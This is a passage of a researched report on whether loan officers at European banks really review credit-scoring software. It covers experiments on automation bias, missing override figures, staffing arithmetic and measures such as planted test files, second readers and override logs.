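Both sets of records are more than a decade old, and European data protection law has since changed. They still show that it can be inaccurate to say either that the software decides or that a person does.

### Do bankers correct an AI's bad advice?

The European Commission's experiment on discrimination, described earlier, tested this. Bankers and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants on their own, with help from a fair AI, or with help from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on their AI could lead them to discriminate.

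The loan applicants had each received 100 units of play money, which tripled to 300 before they decided how much to pay back. The average repayment figures in the table come from Gaudeul and colleagues.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Without AI, the bankers did no better than chance, and neither AI improved their results. They would have earned more by following the recommendations, though the gain may be smaller than the table shows. The researchers trained and checked the AI on the same group of about 500 applicants, which can make a model look better than it is.

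Across both professions, participants followed even the AI's strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% agreement expected by chance.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment in which participants didn't correct an AI's discrimination. Participants without AI slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared among those with the fair AI, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men and became less likely to choose Italians. Participants rejected much of the discriminatory AI's advice, but they rejected the fair AI's advice just as often, so they weren't objecting to the discrimination. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission team behind the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent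 discrimination.

Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed its recommendations than those who said they hadn't. If bankers can't accurately describe how they used a recommendation a few minutes earlier, the general accounts they gave in the interviews and the ECB's workshops of how they review scores may also be unreliable.

The experiment differs from work in a credit department. More than 90% of the bankers supervised other employees, so many were probably not loan officers. About a third of the German bankers had never used decision-support software at work, compared with 7% of the Italians. Participants had a few euros at stake and no queue of cases waiting. In interviews afterwards, they also complained that they never learned whether their choices or the AI's had been right, a problem that a risk analyst would share if they never heard how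 loans turned out.

### A test at a German savings bank

The study closest to a field experiment took place at one of Germany's largest savings banks in 2021. It concerned investment advice, but the investments were personal loans, so the advisers had to judge whether borrowers would default. Yang and colleagues showed each of 27 experienced advisers ten past loans from an online lending platform, with seven facts about each, such as the borrower's income and occupation and the purpose of the loan. The advisers rated the risk and said whether a customer should invest, then saw an AI's risk rating and could change their answers.

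The advisers' final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases. They would have agreed with it on many loans anyway, so this figure overstates how often they followed it. Seeing the AI's rating moved them closer to it, but their final ratings still differed from the AI's by almost one step on average on a seven-step risk scale.

The advisers' recommendations were right less often than the AI's, but the difference was only 3 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. With only 27 advisers, the experiment can't rule out a real loss of several points or a small gain.

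Each adviser took about ten minutes to assess all ten loans. One minute per loan is very short, but the advisers had only seven facts and could not phone the borrower. They also earned 10 euros for a correct answer on a loan chosen at random, which gave them a reason to try.

The researchers then gave the advice to the bank's customers, who were more likely to follow it when told that a banker had worked with the AI than when told that it came from the AI alone. A follow-up online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement increased people's emotional trust in the advice but didn't make them think it was more accurate. An employee's involvement may therefore reassure a loan applicant even if the review adds nothing, so customer satisfaction is a poor test of whether anyone really reviewed a score.

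### Which figures are missing?

No bank, supervisor, trade union or auditor is known to have published, in English, German, French, Italian or Spanish, the override rates, review times or number of reviewing staff for consumer loans at a European bank. The closest figures come from the two sets of loan records.

| | Mortgages, 2008–2011 | Consumer loans, 2008–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that went to a risk manager | 11% | None |
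| Referred applications approved | About 80% | – |
| Automatic refusals | Less than 1% | 13% |
| Applications per loan officer | Unknown | About 43 in 26 months |
| Minutes per review | Unknown | – |

The 80% is an approval rate and can't stand in for an override rate, because a yellow light gives no clear recommendation to override.

Banks probably have much of the missing information. They record applications, ratings and results, and their systems can often show when someone opened a file and when they made a decision. For *Hardening Soft Information*, Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016) obtained detailed records of how a large European bank built its credit scores and approved loans, though only for companies. According to Züger and colleagues, audits of German banks also look at staffing levels. The audit results could show whether a bank has enough analysts for its yellow cases, but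 no such audit is known to be public.

### Can the staff and the court both be right?

The credit risk expert told the Berlin researchers that people make the decisions, while the Wiesbaden court found that a poor score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases". These accounts seem to conflict, but both can be right if they refer to different loan applications.

Suppose 120 of the example bank's 1,200 daily applicants have a bureau score that the bank considers too low. The software refuses 114 of them and refers the other 6 to analysts because their files contain something unusual. The analysts approve 2. The bank has then refused 118 of the 120, or 98%, which fits the court's description. The analysts also decide 294 other referred cases that day. If they approve 80% of these after a proper review, the expert's description is accurate too. Both descriptions can be accurate because the analysts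 rarely see the applicants the court was concerned with.

The two sides were also talking about different kinds of loans. The SCHUFA case began with an application for 5,000 euros, the sort of small loan that the ECB says banks often automate. The German study also covered much larger loans. The parental-leave case was a home loan, and the adviser who described the severance case worked with business customers. Staff who mostly handle large or unusual loans will naturally say that people make the lending decisions.

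The word "score" can also cause confusion. The expert meant the rating from the bank's own system, and the bureau score is only one part of that rating. An analyst may often override the rating and still never approve anyone with a very low bureau score, because the software has already refused them.

The accounts would conflict only over applications with a poor bureau score that reach an analyst. If a bank's analysts approve a fair number of these, the court's premise is wrong for that bank. If they refuse almost all of them, the bureau score may determine the outcome even in reviewed cases, or the analysts may have other good reasons to refuse. Züger and colleagues' interviews suggest that analysts are free to approve such applicants, but no European bank is known to have published how often its analysts do so.

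## How can a bank keep review effective with limited staff?

A bank can check for itself whether its officers really review scores, and can help them do it better, but most improvements take up officers' time. The example bank has 5,400 minutes of officer time a day for its 300 referred cases, or 18 minutes per case, so any extra step must fit into that time or free up time elsewhere.

### Fewer cases, or better-chosen ones

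The simplest measure is to refer fewer applications. If the bank narrows its referral band from 25% of applications to 20%, officers get 240 cases a day and 22.5 minutes for each. How far the bank can narrow the band depends on how well the software picks out doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases with one system and 29.6% with the other. A bank therefore can't tell from a model's accuracy alone how many officers it needs.

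The drawback is that 60 more applicants a day get an automated answer, and the bank needs a legal basis for each of those decisions. Managers may also respond to the lighter workload by cutting staff, which would leave officers with no more time per case than before.

The bank can also have officers review automatic refusals where the file has an empty field or contradictory entries. There are 18 of these a day, and reviewing them takes 324 minutes, or most of one officer's day. Evidence from medicine supports this approach. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. However, software can detect an empty field much more easily than a wrong one. For example, a file looks complete if the software has counted a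 monthly transfer from the applicant's parents as salary.

A third option is to cap the number of cases each officer reviews per day. With a limit of 20, officers still have 18 minutes per case when the referral rate rises. No known study has tested a cap in lending, but there is indirect evidence that time matters. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists shifted their assessments further towards AI advice when they were under time pressure. Chen and colleagues found that the Chinese officers contributed less to profit on loans they approved during their peak hours, from 10 to 11 in the morning and from 4 to 5 in the afternoon. The difference was 0.23 percentage points of the amount borrowed, or 23 euros on a 10,000-euro loan. That finding supports spreading cases over the day as much as limiting their number.

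A daily cap on the number of files each officer reviews takes no extra officer time, but applicants wait longer on busy days. Because the cap limits files rather than minutes, an officer could still rush through 20 files by noon. The bank could count a difficult file as two, but it would still need a fair way to handle files above the cap.

### Should officers judge before they see the score?

Recording a first view takes 900 minutes a day, as calculated earlier. Whether it is worth that time depends on what officers do when the system disagrees with them.

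*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgements that support having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's assessment. Participants who judged first were more accurate than those who had already seen a wrong AI assessment. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment first appeared to help in the smaller experiment, but there was no significant difference in the larger one.

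Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found a less favourable trade-off. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, they saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own. Under this arrangement they followed the AI less often, including when it was right, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

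One option is to send disagreements between the officer and the AI to a second officer instead of asking the first to reconsider. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides only if they disagree. They applied it to more than 41,000 existing human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and predicting rearrests, and found it 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

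The gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who received the AI's advice switched to its answer in only 34% of these cases, while the second person agreed with the AI in 71%. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people who received advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The procedure therefore led to fewer mistakes overall but let through more of the AI's mistakes, which human review is supposed to catch.

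It would also use a lot of staff time. People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. At that rate, the example bank's 300 referrals would need another 100 reviews, leaving 13.5 minutes per review. Disagreement might be more common in a referral band, which excludes the clear cases.

A rule that loan officers must form their own view before seeing the score may become less effective over time. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested such methods within single sessions. Communications of the ACM reports that people who already tend to think things through benefited most from these methods.

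### Overrides and training

Officers who fear blame are less willing to depart from a recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a design principle that overriding a system should not harm anyone's career when an employer measures how many cases people finish. A bank could exclude the time spent explaining overrides from officers' targets, and avoid penalizing an officer for one default if they gave a good reason for the override. For example, if an officer overrides the system to approve 20 applicants who each have a PD of 5%, at least one will probably default even if all 20 decisions were sensible.

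This protection could also cover an officer who favours applicants from home or wants to reach a sales target. In ASU News, Lu advises setting rules for when staff may override a recommendation and regularly checking how overrides affect both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. Managers can then judge an officer's overrides together.

Training can show officers cases the model got wrong and teach them which facts it never receives, such as the end date of an employment contract. Züger and colleagues recommend that banks also appoint someone to oversee the whole decision process and keep explaining it to the staff involved. Two half-days of training a year for 15 officers would take 5,400 minutes, or one day of the department's review time. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues more broadly for helping people learn as they work with AI. For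 loan officers, this would include hearing how their loans turned out.

Training must also give officers a realistic estimate of how often the system is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which a reviewer checked AI drafts, 30% of which contained an error. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews when told that the error rate was 3%, but made at least one in every review when it knew the true rate. A bank could discourage checking in the same way by repeating a vendor's overoptimistic accuracy figure to its officers. Training also goes out of date when the vendor changes the model.

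### Second readers and test cases

A second officer can reassess a random sample of cases without seeing the first decision. Reviewing 5% of the referred cases, or 15 files a day, takes 270 minutes. The sample should also include some of the 900 applications that the software decides alone, since nobody has looked at them.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food benefits, suggests that checking AI-flagged cases works better alongside ordinary review than alone. Even when the AI flagged every error it was designed to detect, 21 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors with AI-guided checks alone, compared with 27 when ordinary review was added.

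When a second reading shows that two officers disagree, the bank still doesn't know which of them is right. Second readings are also too few to judge individual officers, because 15 a day amount to only about 20 per officer in a month.

Test cases with known errors avoid the first problem. Airport software already inserts pictures of guns or bombs into X-ray images of luggage, and at many airports EU rules require screeners who miss too many to retrain and pass a test. A bank could plant a file in which the software has counted the parents' transfer as salary. A past loan that defaulted would be a poor test, because approving it may have been reasonable at the time. One planted file per officer per week would take an average of 54 minutes a day.

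Test cases may also help officers find mistakes. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. The students found more of these rare targets when the researchers added displays that always or often contained a T and told them afterwards whether it had been there. In a later experiment, the benefit depended on how often the added displays contained the same kind of target. Officers who keep getting planted salary mistakes may therefore get better at finding salary mistakes but improve little at finding other kinds.

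The test files also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated test images, and 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scenario. A loan officer could spot a fake even more easily by phoning the applicant. The bank would need a colleague to answer the call, or it could limit the test to errors that an officer can find in the documents.

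### Why an agreement rate says little

Suppose the system makes a recommendation in each of 400 referred cases, and the bank knows that 20 of the recommendations are wrong. An officer overrides 12 recommendations, including 5 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Officer agrees | Officer overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sound recommendations | 373 | 7 | 380 |
| Total | 388 | 12 | 400 |

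The officer agreed with 97% of the system's 400 recommendations, but caught 5 of its 20 errors and overturned 7 of its 380 sound recommendations. The bank therefore made 378 correct decisions, two fewer than if it had followed the system every time. Another officer with the same agreement rate could have caught 12 errors or none. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the same point about research on AI advice, where agreement alone doesn't show whether people were right to agree.

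Counting right answers isn't enough either, because some mistakes cost more than others. If each of the 5 corrections prevented a default on a car loan and each of the 7 mistakes turned away a good borrower, the officer saved the bank 30,000 euros and cost it 2,800. The count also depends on chance, since an officer who catches 40% of errors in the long run would catch 5 or fewer out of 20 about one time in eight.

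*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing an officer's override rate with the system's measured error rate. This exposes an officer who never overrides a system known to make mistakes. But it would not flag the officer in the table, who overrides the system in 3% of cases when it is wrong in 5%.

Review times can reveal decisions made too quickly for anyone to have read the file, but an officer can easily defeat this check by leaving the file open. A short time can also be a good sign, or be unrelated to the quality of the review. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

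A record of what the officer checked is more useful. In the experiment on AI drafts, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 missed errors came from reviews where they had not looked at such a line. But an officer who knows that the bank counts opened payslips can open them without reading them.

Override logs add the officer's reasons, which managers can later compare with repayments. But if managers set a target for overrides, officers can meet it by changing loan amounts by 100 euros and pasting the same reason into every file. They can also avoid an override by altering the data, as officers did at the European bank that allowed repeated ratings, so the log has to include every changed entry. Planted errors and blind second readings are harder to game because officers don't know which files the bank will check. The logs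 are therefore better for deciding where to look more closely than for grading officers.

### What does the vendor have to supply?

The table shows how much officer time each measure takes at the example bank and what help it requires from the vendor of the scoring or decision engine.

| Measure | Officer time | Needed from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Refer 20% of applications instead of 25% | Frees 1,080 minutes a day | Uncertainty estimates |
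| Send 18 incomplete or contradictory refusals to officers | 324 minutes a day | Reason codes and markers for missing data |
| Cap of 20 cases per officer | None, but some applicants wait | Notice of model changes |
| First view before the score | 900 minutes a day | An option to hide the score |
| Second reader for 5% of referred cases | 270 minutes a day | Nothing |
| One test case per officer per week | 54 minutes a day | A test mode |
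| Protection for reasoned overrides | 150 minutes a day for 30 explanations | A log of overrides and changed data |
| Two half-days of training a year | 5,400 minutes a year | Known weaknesses and notice of model changes |

Referring fewer cases would free enough time for all the other measures except the first view. The remaining 240 cases would then get about 19 minutes each, only one minute more than before, because those measures would take up most of the time saved.

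An uncertainty estimate shows how far the bank can rely on a particular score. The car buyer's PD of 4.5% might be accurate to within a percentage point if the model was trained on thousands of similar borrowers, but if it was trained on very few, the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 10%. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people relied less on an AI's wrong suggestions when the screen showed its confidence.

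The bank needs a test mode because a made-up applicant could otherwise enter the vendor's statistics or trigger a real credit inquiry. It also needs notice of model changes so it can adjust staffing and check whether its planted errors are still errors.

### Automating openly and reviewing appeals

The strongest alternative is to stop reviewing routine loans. The bank would tell customers that software decides, use a single cut-off score, and have its loan officers handle objections to refusals. Some banks already work similarly in fraud detection, where the ECB reports that people may become involved only afterwards, for instance when a customer complains.

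If the software decides and officers review only appeals, applicants with the same data get the same answer, and the bank doesn't pay for reviews that add nothing. This is also more honest than having an officer sign off on the software's result. Applicants who appeal can supply the missing fact themselves, so officers don't have to guess which files need a phone call.

Officers could also spend longer on contested cases. If the software refuses 330 of the 1,200 daily applicants and 10% of those refused appeal, three officers can give each of the 33 cases almost 33 minutes. If half appeal, the bank needs all 15 officers to give each case that much time.

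No known study reports how many refused loan applicants in Europe ask for a review, so a bank would have to offer reviews and count the requests. The number may well be small. Banking experts told Züger and colleagues that consumers know too little about the criteria for credit decisions, and it is hard to contest a refusal without knowing the reason. Many people will also apply to another bank instead. If 30 of the 330 refusals are wrong and one in ten of those applicants appeals, officers can correct at most 3 of the 30 errors.

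Limiting officers to appeals creates a more serious problem for the bank, because nobody appeals against an approval. The risk managers in Berg's mortgage study probably prevented defaults mainly by turning down applicants whom the loan officer would have approved. Officers who handled only appeals would never see such applications.

The lender that Chen and colleagues studied let AI decide every application from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought loan officers back. A new 24% cap on interest rates meant the lender could no longer make up for high risk by charging more. Competition had also pushed it to lend to a wider range of small businesses, for which soft information probably matters more. A European bank that makes standard car loans may have less reason to bring loan officers back.

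A bank could partly make up for limited staff by having officers check a sample of automatic decisions and all incomplete files, whether or not the customer appeals. It would still have to meet the conditions of Article 22 of the GDPR, including the customer's right to human intervention where that right applies.

### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 41 policy documents, including the GDPR, and argues that requiring a person to check an algorithm can do more harm than good. Green notes that much of the analysis also applies outside government.

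The argument against relying on human review starts from the claim that people are bad at it. Organisations adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, then ask people to check the predictions. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, and studies have found that people's overrides tend to make decisions worse. The second step is that, because everyone assumes the checks work, organisations feel safe using systems they should repair or abandon. If something goes wrong, they can blame the employee who reviewed the decision instead of the managers and vendors who designed the process.

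Green cites Austria's public employment service, which praised its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective but also defended it as a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review. A bank could similarly advertise the accuracy of its scores, then point to its analysts when a customer complains.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification. A bank's board or supervisor could require the same evidence, although a private bank has no obvious equivalent of public approval.

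*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) is more hopeful that oversight can be effective, provided an organisation designs it deliberately and evaluates it. It gives a role to developers and compliance officers as well as to the person handling the case. Some evidence from banking also counts against the first step of Green's argument. The risk managers Berg studied appear to have prevented many defaults, and Yang and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality when bankers had the final say over AI advice.

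Green would rather fix an algorithm that ignores an important fact than rely on people to make up for it. This works for common situations, such as severance pay, where a new field would have helped the man close to retirement, but a bank can't add a field for every unusual circumstance. Green also accepts that better design could improve human oversight, but says how much is an open empirical question. A bank can begin to answer it for its own officers by planting errors and checking how often they catch them, which takes less than an hour of officer time a day.
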